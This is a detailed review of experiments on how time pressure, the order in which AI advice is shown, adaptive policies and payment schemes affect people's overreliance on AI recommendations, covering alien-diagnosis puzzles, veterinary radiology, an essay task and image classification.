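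Swaroop and colleagues also point out that each alien was a new logic puzzle, so participants may have been reasoning carefully throughout. Asking people to answer first is meant to prompt careful reasoning, so it would help less in such a task than in one that people usually do by intuition. The experiment had no group that saw a recommendation without a reason. Such a recommendation might do more harm when it comes first, because participants could check it only against the full set of rules.

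### Points in a 20-minute shift

One way to combine scores and times is to calculate how many points each group would earn in a fixed time. Someone who takes 41 seconds per alien can treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes, which at 0.74 points per alien comes to 21.7 points.

| With timers | Seconds per alien | Aliens in 20 minutes | Score per alien | Points in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-before | 41 | 29.3 | 0.74 | 21.7 |
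| AI-after | 55 | 21.8 | 0.76 | 16.6 |
| No AI | 44 | 27.3 | 0.51 | 13.9 |

AI-before yields about 30 per cent more points than AI-after, almost entirely because it is faster. The margin is a little over 5 points, with an uncertainty of about 1.5 points judging by the published standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Dividing 1,200 seconds by the average time slightly understates how many aliens each group treated, because fast participants treat more aliens than slow ones, but the understatement is proportionally similar for both orders. Without timers, the same calculation gives 12.2 points for AI-before, 12.0 for AI-after and 9.2 without AI, so the order hardly mattered.

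AI-before had a similar lead in the timed shifts of the first experiment, with 22.2 points against 16.1 for AI-after. People without AI earned 17.3 points, slightly more than people with AI-after. But the groups without AI were small, and their scores with timers differed between the experiments (0.59 and 0.51), so it is unclear whether AI-after is better than no help when the number of cases treated matters.

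A points total also rewards carelessness. A participant who accepted every recommendation after 10 seconds would treat 120 aliens and earn 84 points, nearly four times as many as the AI-before group. Even at 38 seconds per alien, accepting everything would earn slightly more than that group did, because the group spent about 40 seconds per alien and raised the score only from 0.70 to 0.74. But the researchers told participants that treating patients correctly was important, and few real jobs would tolerate that many wrong treatments in exchange for more correct ones.

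### When AI-after comes out ahead

The points calculation assumes that another alien is always waiting. If there are only 20 aliens to treat, AI-before participants would finish in 13 minutes and 40 seconds with 14.8 points, and AI-after participants would finish in 18 minutes and 20 seconds with 15.2 points. If both groups finish before the shift ends, speed doesn't matter and AI-after is better because it earns more points.

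Even then, the extra time adds little. AI-after takes 14 more seconds per alien and gains 0.02 points, about 0.0014 points per second. AI-before earns about 0.018 points per second when there are more aliens to treat. Answering first is therefore worthwhile only if each extra second would otherwise be worth less than about a twelfth of that.

Costly mistakes favour AI-after more strongly. Suppose that accepting a flawed recommendation costs *k* points, in addition to the points that the patient would have earned with the best medicine. With timers, AI-before participants accepted 59 per cent of the flawed recommendations, which made up 40 per cent of all recommendations, so they accepted a flawed one for 23.6 per cent of aliens. For AI-after the figure is 17.6 per cent. Over 20 minutes, this comes to 6.9 aliens with AI-before and 3.8 with AI-after:

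AI-before: 21.7 − 6.9 × k

AI-after: 16.6 − 3.8 × k

AI-after scores higher than AI-before once the penalty, *k*, is more than about 1.7 points. For example, if *k* is 3, AI-before scores about 1 point and AI-after about 5. If only the plainly wrong medicines do harm, and they make up half of the flawed recommendations people accepted, the threshold rises to about 3.3 points. The true threshold could be higher still, because people probably accept second-best medicines, which pass a quick check, more readily than wrong ones.

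Whether such a penalty is realistic depends on the work. An emergency doctor who gives a dangerous drug may do far more harm than a correct treatment does good, but patients who wait longer because the doctor is slower may also come to harm. The calculation leaves out the harm from waiting, because aliens that nobody reached scored zero.

### Which part of the decision is short

With AI-after, people can be short of time before their first answer or before their final one. The alien experiments did not vary time pressure separately at these two points, but Cao and colleagues did, in tasks on spatial reasoning and estimating the number of objects.

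People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer for the final decision. The effect of shortening the first stage depended on the task, so a weaker first answer did not reliably make people rely on the AI. Participants tended to stick to their first answers. The effect of time for the final decision seems to contradict the idea that a deadline increases reliance, but it fits a design in which people answer first. To follow the AI, they have to change their own answer, which takes time, so keeping it is easier when the second stage is short.

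Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment, which shortened only the first stage, is consistent with this: participants deferred to the AI in about half of the disagreements at every viewing time. In the alien experiment, by contrast, both stages had a suggested time limit, and overreliance with AI-after rose slightly. The shorter first stage may have left more participants with wrong answers that matched the AI's, or with answers they did not want to defend, while the short second stage may have had the opposite effect. Swaroop and colleagues note that the result probably depends on how much pressure people felt in each stage.

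The earlier formula for joint accuracy shows why it matters how a fixed amount of time is divided. Suppose a person has 30 seconds. If they spend 20 seconds answering alone and 10 weighing the advice, their first answers are right 70 per cent of the time and they follow the AI in 30 per cent of disagreements. If they spend 10 seconds answering alone and 20 weighing the advice, their first answers are right 65 per cent of the time and they follow the AI in 50 per cent of disagreements. These figures are invented, but the directions of the changes follow from the results above.

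| AI accuracy | 20 seconds to answer, 10 to weigh | 10 seconds to answer, 20 to weigh |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70.0% | 67.5% |
| 90% | 76.0% | 77.5% |

If the AI is no better than the person, the person should spend the time on the first stage. If the AI is much better, the person should answer quickly and leave time to change the answer. More time in the second stage could also help people tell right advice from wrong, especially if there is an explanation to read. That would be another reason to protect the second stage, but the formula leaves it out. People followed the AI more often when they had longer, but this doesn't show whether they became better at choosing when to follow it.

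### Radiologists reading X-rays

*Who Goes First?* tested the order on 19 veterinary radiologists working for Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs, with no time limit, and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI displayed its confidence in each finding and flagged those at 60 per cent or higher. Eleven radiologists saw this information with the image, and eight had to record their own findings first.

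When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists with AI-before marked it as present 71 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for AI-after. This difference was significant only at the experiment's lenient 0.1 level (p = 0.07). Stronger evidence comes from comparing findings just below and just above the 60 per cent confidence threshold, because the AI was about equally confident in both but flagged only those above. At the threshold, the share of findings that radiologists marked as present jumped by 24 percentage points with AI-before and by 11 with AI-after.

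The flags can't explain most of the jump with AI-after, because these radiologists first answered without seeing them and rarely changed their minds. Some of the jump probably reflects the findings themselves or how the researchers fitted the curves. The flags' influence on the AI-before group is therefore closer to the difference between the two jumps, about 13 points.

The radiologists who saw the AI's recommendation after giving their own answer revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5 per cent of those on which they and the AI first disagreed. Lay participants in the experiments by Hua and colleagues and by Spillner and colleagues switched in more than 40 per cent of disagreements. Specialists have more reason than lay people to trust their own judgement, but the AI was more accurate than the radiologists on most measures, so they probably ignored a good deal of useful advice.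 This fits the concern that people pay too little attention to advice that arrives after they have finished their analysis.

Seeing the AI first did not make the radiologists much more accurate. Overall accuracy was 91 per cent with AI-before, 90 per cent with AI-after and 94 per cent for the AI alone. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because only 7 per cent of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have scored 93 per cent. Of the findings that each group marked, 42 per cent were present with AI-before and 39 per cent with AI-after, compared with 52 per cent for the AI alone. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant on either measure.

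Anchoring on the AI helped radiologists when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, the AI-before group was right 96 per cent of the time when the AI was right, and the AI-after group 94 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the AI-before group was right 62 per cent of the time and the AI-after group 66 per cent. Showing the flags first increased their influence mainly on less serious findings. Radiologists marked flagged findings that need immediate care about equally often in both orders, at 67 and 65 per cent, perhaps because they looked harder at those. A deadline could take away the time for that extra look, but the experiment didn't test this.

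The researchers expected answering first to take longer, but radiologists spent an average of 189 seconds per image with AI-before and 191 with AI-after. The uncertainty in the difference is roughly 40 seconds, so the experiment can't rule out that answering first adds half a minute or more. The order might matter less for time here than it did with the aliens because a radiologist has to search the whole image for 33 findings whether or not the AI has already suggested some, whereas an alien's recommended medicine can spare the participant most of the rules. The radiologists who answered first also often spent very little time on the AI's findings afterwards.

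The AI-after group liked their arrangement less. They found the AI useful for 17 per cent of images, compared with 36 per cent for the AI-before group, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.11). When asked on a seven-point scale whether the AI made them faster, they gave an average rating of 2.5, compared with 4.2 from the AI-before group. Some described ruling out a false flag as an extra step. A busy clinician who felt the same way might stop looking at the AI, and AI-after would then have no benefit.

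### An assistant that arrives early or late

The order can matter in longer tasks too, where a person has minutes instead of seconds and uses the AI for more than a recommendation. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 online participants to act as city council members. In the scenario, a company had contaminated the city's water and offered to pay for dealing with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay on whether to accept the offer.

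Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. People in a pilot test without a limit took about 20 minutes, so the short limit was about half the time needed and the long one was more than enough. Some participants could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o about the documents, either throughout, only in the first third of the time or only in the last third, and the rest had no chatbot. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements of their reliability, and lost points for made-up information, repetition and writing errors.

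| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

The best arrangement with 10 minutes was among the worst with 30. The effect of chatbot access depended significantly on the time available (p < 0.001), but the individual comparisons are less certain. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it at the end, but not significantly better than those who never had it. With 30 minutes, no individual difference in essay scores was significant.

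Zhi and colleagues recorded what participants did, which helps explain the pattern. With 10 minutes, people who got the chatbot last had 200 seconds with it, in which they added an average of only 0.68 arguments to their essays. About 38 per cent said they couldn't use it effectively. People who had it first used it mostly to summarize the documents, which they would otherwise have had to read quickly.

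With 30 minutes, people who started with the chatbot produced, on average, about as many arguments that it hadn't already given them as they did with the short limit, while people who started alone produced about two more. Those who had the chatbot throughout also remembered the main ideas of fewer documents, with an average score of 2.0 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for those without it. They had time to read the documents closely but seem not to have done so. This resembles anchoring, although it could also mean that they thought the chatbot had already done the reading.

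Getting the chatbot late helped people when they had time to use it. With 30 minutes, they wrote about as many arguments as people without it, but their essays were less one-sided. Eight of the 48 had argued only against the company's offer before they got access, and they then added an average of 2.2 arguments in its favour that the chatbot had also presented. This kind of correction works only if people have already formed a view and have time left to revise it.

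Two differences limit the comparison between the essay task and the alien task. Participants in the essay task could ask the chatbot for a summary, a list of arguments or a verdict, while participants in the alien task always got a verdict. The researchers also found no errors in the chatbot's account of the documents during testing, so the essay experiment did not measure what happens when the AI is wrong. In the alien task, answering first helped when the AI was wrong, and this is also when a chatbot that helps from the start could do the most damage under a short deadline.

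## Adapting the help and the time to the person and the case

The alien experiments compared group averages, but participants differed widely in how they used the AI. In both experiments, Swaroop and colleagues split the participants who had AI help in half, calling those who accepted flawed recommendations more often "overreliers" and the rest "not-overreliers".

### People who overrely and people who don't

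In the second experiment, people who overrelied in the first ten minutes tended to do so again in the last ten, with or without timers. In the first experiment, behaviour in the opening shift predicted later behaviour only if that shift was timed. Only 41 people in this analysis started with an untimed shift, so the lack of a relationship in that group could be chance. But it fits the earlier finding that people change how they work after working under a timer. How someone behaves without time pressure may therefore be a poor guide to how they will behave in a rush.

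Not-overreliers scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI, whichever order they saw and with or without timers. With timers, overreliers scored higher than people without AI, but not significantly higher than the AI alone.

Some of this follows from how the researchers made the groups, because rejecting flawed advice is one way to score points. They therefore repeated the analysis, grouping people by the first ten minutes and scoring them on the last ten, and got nearly the same results. But they still compared not-overreliers with everyone who worked unaided, including people who were bad at the puzzles. People who are good at the puzzles spot bad advice more easily and would also do well alone, so skill may explain part of the not-overreliers' lead.

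### A rule for choosing the order

The second experiment, like the first, had a mixed group that got AI-before, AI-after or no help at random. About half the puzzles were hard, meaning participants had to rule out more medicines to be sure of the best one. Swaroop and colleagues used the mixed group with timers to explore which order suited which participants.

On hard puzzles, overreliers scored 55 per cent with AI-before and 70 per cent with AI-after. On easy puzzles, they did equally well in both orders and were faster with AI-before. Not-overreliers scored about the same in both orders and were usually faster with AI-before. This suggests the following procedure for people under time pressure:

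1. Calculate how often the person has accepted flawed recommendations so far.
2. Estimate whether the new case is easy or hard.
3. If the person accepts flawed recommendations more often than most people and the case is hard, ask for their own answer before showing the recommendation.
4. Otherwise, show the recommendation with the case.

For the first step, the system needs cases in which the AI was wrong and the right answer is now known. A hospital may not learn the right answer for weeks, if ever. For the second step, the system needs an estimate of difficulty, and the researchers suggest using the AI's own uncertainty. That would not have worked in their experiment, because they made the AI equally accurate on easy and hard puzzles. Outside the laboratory, too, a case can be hard for a person and easy for an AI.

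The evidence for the rule is thin. The mixed group with timers had about 46 members, about 23 of them overreliers. At 54 seconds per alien, each overrelier saw only about four hard puzzles in each order. The 15-point gain comes from roughly 85 puzzles per order, which implies a standard error of about 7 points. The researchers also split the participants after the experiment and compared several combinations of person, puzzle and order, which makes a chance finding more likely.

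Personality traits did not significantly predict who overrelied, so the results don't support replacing the first step with a more convenient questionnaire. The paper reports correlation coefficients for these tests, and for the link between overreliance and speed, that do not fit their p-values. For example, it reports a coefficient of −0.04 with a p-value of 0.0008, but a correlation that small among 138 people would have a p-value of about 0.6. The figures may be regression coefficients, so they can't be used to judge how strong these links are.

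### Whether adaptation worked

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, tested adaptation on the alien task. Participants worked for 20 minutes with the same displayed timers, and the AI was again about 70 per cent accurate.

In the first experiment, with 147 people, the researchers looked for a quick way to identify overreliers. They inserted probe questions in which they had the AI recommend a wrong medicine. Easy probes identified overreliers better than hard ones, presumably because almost anyone may rely on the AI when a puzzle is hard. Two easy probes, which participants reached in about six minutes, were enough to classify 92 per cent of people correctly. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers defined overreliers by all the flawed advice they accepted in the first ten minutes,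 including the advice in the probes.

Personality was again an unreliable predictor of overreliance. In the first experiment, overreliers had a lower need for cognition (the enjoyment of effortful thinking) and were less open to experience. Neither difference was significant in the second experiment, which had 526 participants, and overreliers there differed in other traits instead.

The second experiment did not test the procedure above. The researchers went back to the mixed group's data, took the AI's certainty into account as well, and derived two policies:

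- **Policy for overreliers:** show the recommendation with the case if the AI is certain, and show nothing if it is uncertain.
- **Policy for not-overreliers:** show the recommendation with the case, except on easy puzzles where the AI is certain, when the person answers first.

After two probes, each participant got one of four policies: the one for their own group, the one for the other group, AI-before every time, or a random mix. Across all participants, the personalised policies did not significantly improve accuracy. Overreliers did better with their own policy than with any alternative. Not-overreliers were about equally accurate with all four policies, but slower with their own than with AI-before.

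The paper reports scores relative to the AI's. Adding back the AI's 0.70 gives the points each group would earn in 20 minutes, as in the earlier comparison of the two orders.

| Policy | Overreliers: score, seconds per alien | Points in 20 minutes | Not-overreliers: score, seconds per alien | Points in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for overreliers | 0.73, 32.5 | 27.0 | 0.78, 39.8 | 23.5 |
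| Designed for not-overreliers | 0.67, 37.5 | 21.4 | 0.75, 50.6 | 17.8 |
| Always AI-before | 0.67, 31.0 | 25.9 | 0.79, 43.5 | 21.8 |
| Random mix | 0.60, 39.1 | 18.4 | 0.79, 48.6 | 19.5 |

The policy designed for overreliers earned the most points in both groups. Its small lead over AI-before could be due to chance, but not-overreliers did clearly worse with the policy designed for them than with AI-before. Sorting people into groups therefore gained nothing here, since giving everyone the overreliers' policy would have worked at least as well.

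The researchers treated the AI as uncertain exactly when its recommendation was plainly wrong, so that policy withheld every plainly wrong recommendation and no others. Even with this advantage, the possible gain was limited. Wrong recommendations made up a fifth of the total, and unaided people with timers scored 0.51 in the 2024 experiment. Withholding wrong advice from someone who would always have accepted it therefore gains at most about 0.2 × 0.51, or 0.10 points per alien. Overreliers gained 0.06 over AI-before. The gain from a real AI would be smaller because it is sometimes confidently wrong and sometimes needlessly unsure.

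Swaroop and colleagues think that not-overreliers were slow with their own policy because of the habits they formed early. Those who saw a random mix throughout learned to check the advice. They accepted 55 per cent of second-best medicines, which pass a quick check, but only 18 per cent of wrong ones. Those with their own policy accepted 41 per cent of wrong medicines, and their habits varied more. Some checked the advice, some followed it and some ignored it, which took much longer. In the first experiment, where everyone had a random mix for ten minutes before the policies began, not-overreliers took about as long with each policy. This explanation is exploratory, but it suggests that a system that adapts early also affects how people learn to use it.

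Adaptation has worked better in research that was not about deadlines. Buçinca, Gajos and Malaya used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from feedback which action works best, to decide whether to give a full recommendation, a partial explanation or no answer. The system based this choice on the person's skill and need for cognition and on the AI's confidence. According to Harvard's engineering school, participants chose exercise programmes for invented patients in two experiments with 316 and 964 people. They were significantly more accurate with the version trained for accuracy than when they always received a recommendation and an explanation. The school does not mention a time limit.

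*Adjust for Trust* reduced overreliance with forced pauses timed according to how much the user trusted the AI. The AI was right 71 per cent of the time in one version and 64 per cent in an overconfident one. Like AI-after, a pause reduces overreliance by taking up time, so it would be harder to justify under a deadline.

### Help that appears only sometimes

Withholding help in some cases may change how people treat the help they do get. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, had people predict whether defendants would reoffend. They trained a classifier to show the AI's advice only when the AI was more likely to be right than the person. According to Swaroop and colleagues, this improved people's performance, and people relied on the advice more when they saw it less often. They call this the scarcity effect. The added reliance is useful if the system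 selects good advice to show, but harmful if the advice shown is no better than usual.

In the alien task, the mixed group got help on about two thirds of the puzzles, chosen at random. Without timers, its members overrelied on AI-before significantly more than people who always had it (p = 0.001), but with timers they did not. The researchers conclude that time pressure had already raised reliance and the scarcity of help did not raise it further, though they think a smaller effect might appear under milder pressure.

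They found no scarcity effect with AI-after, although Noti and Chen did. Noti and Chen's participants needed only about 10 seconds per question, compared with 50 to 60 seconds per alien. People may trust their own answer more after spending longer on it.

The first alien experiment casts doubt on the claim that the effect disappears under time pressure. The mixed group saw AI-before and AI-after about equally often, so if scarcity made no difference, its overreliance should fall about halfway between that of the group that always had AI-before and the group that always had AI-after.

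| | Halfway between the AI-before and AI-after groups | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, untimed shifts | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| First experiment, timed shifts | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Second experiment, no timers | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Second experiment, timers | 0.52 | 0.44 |

In the first experiment, the mixed group overrelied more than expected by about the same amount in timed and untimed shifts. The researchers did not test for scarcity there, and the standard errors are about 0.05, but the results differ in direction from those of the second experiment, so it is unclear whether the effect persists under a deadline.

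### Dividing a fixed amount of time

A system can also adapt the time it gives people for each case. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020; journal version 2022), Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed amount of time between cases. They reasoned that if time weakens anchoring on the AI's answer, extra time should go to the cases where moving away from that answer is most likely to help.

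Their first experiment tested that premise. Forty-seven online workers predicted whether students would pass a course, with the AI's prediction on screen from the start. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, in blocks of nine, and could not move on early. The researchers told them the AI was 85 per cent accurate, which was true of the 15 practice cases. In the 36 main cases, it was right only 58 per cent of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed eight correct predictions.

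On the reversed cases, people disagreed with the AI 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25, a statistically significant upward trend. On the other 28 cases, they disagreed about 10 per cent of the time, however long they had. Judging by its published accuracy, the AI was also wrong on about seven of these, so extra time did not noticeably make people question its natural mistakes. The AI had originally got the reversed cases right, so the student's details pointed to the correct answer. When the details are misleading, more time may not help.

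The researchers then derived an allocation rule. Suppose there are *N* cases and *T* seconds in total, and that the AI is confident about a share *h* of the cases and unsure about the remaining share *l*. Each confident case gets the shortest acceptable time, and the unsure cases share what is left:

time for an unsure case = (T / N − h × shortest time) / l

For example, someone with 30 minutes for 120 cases has an average of 15 seconds per case. If the AI is confident about two thirds of the cases and each of those gets the shortest acceptable time, 10 seconds, then each of the other 40 gets (15 − 2/3 × 10) / (1/3) = 25 seconds.

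The proof that this rule is best assumes that more time never lowers accuracy on the unsure cases and never raises it on the confident ones. If both assumptions hold, moving a second from a confident case to an unsure one can't do harm. The second assumption is hard to meet. It holds if people with more time mainly switch from right answers to wrong ones, or if the extra time makes no difference. If more time helps on both kinds of case, the rule is right only if it helps more on the unsure ones. That is likely when the AI is rarely wrong about the confident ones, as in the earlier calculation of when checking is worthwhile.

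The rule also requires the AI's confidence to match its accuracy. With an overconfident AI, people would get the least time on the mistakes they most need to catch. The researchers therefore recommend a minimum time above zero, so that a person still looks at every case.

In their second experiment, the researchers gave people 25 seconds for cases where the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds where it was high. They compared this rule with giving every case the same time and with assigning the long and short times at random. They also tested a version of the rule that displayed the AI's confidence to explain the time limits. This version helped people reject wrong answers when the AI's confidence was low, which was the purpose of the rule, but overall accuracy was roughly the same under every policy.

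### Paying people to decide for themselves

Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh effort against benefit when they decide whether to accept an AI's answer. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe this choice with a simple model. A right answer earns a reward, a wrong one costs a penalty, and solving the case oneself costs effort. Someone who wants to maximise their own gain accepts the AI's answer if

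AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − effort / (reward + penalty)

Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and the person would pay 1 penny to avoid the effort of solving the case. The last term is then 1/6, so if they would be right 80 per cent of the time, they accept any AI that is right more than about 63 per cent of the time. A deadline raises the cost of solving the case.

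The proposed remedy is a bonus for right answers that people work out themselves. In the model, this bonus removes the distortion if it equals the effort divided by the person's chance of being right, which is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 pence in this example.

The experiment gave 180 online participants five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. They saw the AI's answer and its rough confidence with each image, and either accepted the answer or chose a category themselves. The researchers selected the images so that the AI did better on a third of them, people did better on another third, and both did about equally well on the rest. Each group of 60 had a different payment scheme, but the maximum was always £1.80. The last row is an estimate from the rows above.

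| | 6p per right answer | 3p, plus 3p for any right answer of one's own | 3p, plus 6p for a right answer of one's own when the AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people do better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Right answers in five minutes | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |

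Both bonuses sharply reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer. Holstein and colleagues describe this as less overreliance, but the measure also counts cases where the AI was right. People accepted its answer less often even on images where it outperformed them.

The fixed bonus also rewarded participants for pretending to solve images themselves. They could choose to solve an image and then enter the AI's answer, which they did at a rate of 45 per cent with the bonus and 17 per cent without it. Some had probably reached the same answer independently, but others said they did it for the money.

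The bonus for unsure cases raised accuracy most on images where people do better than the AI, by about 7 percentage points. Over all images, the gain was only 1 point. The paper reports this gain as highly significant, but the effect size it gives, 0.09 standard deviations, is far too small to be significant with 60 people per group, so the overall gain could easily be due to chance. People with this bonus also reported a higher mental load. They finished fewer images, so they gave about one fewer right answer in five minutes than people with no bonus.
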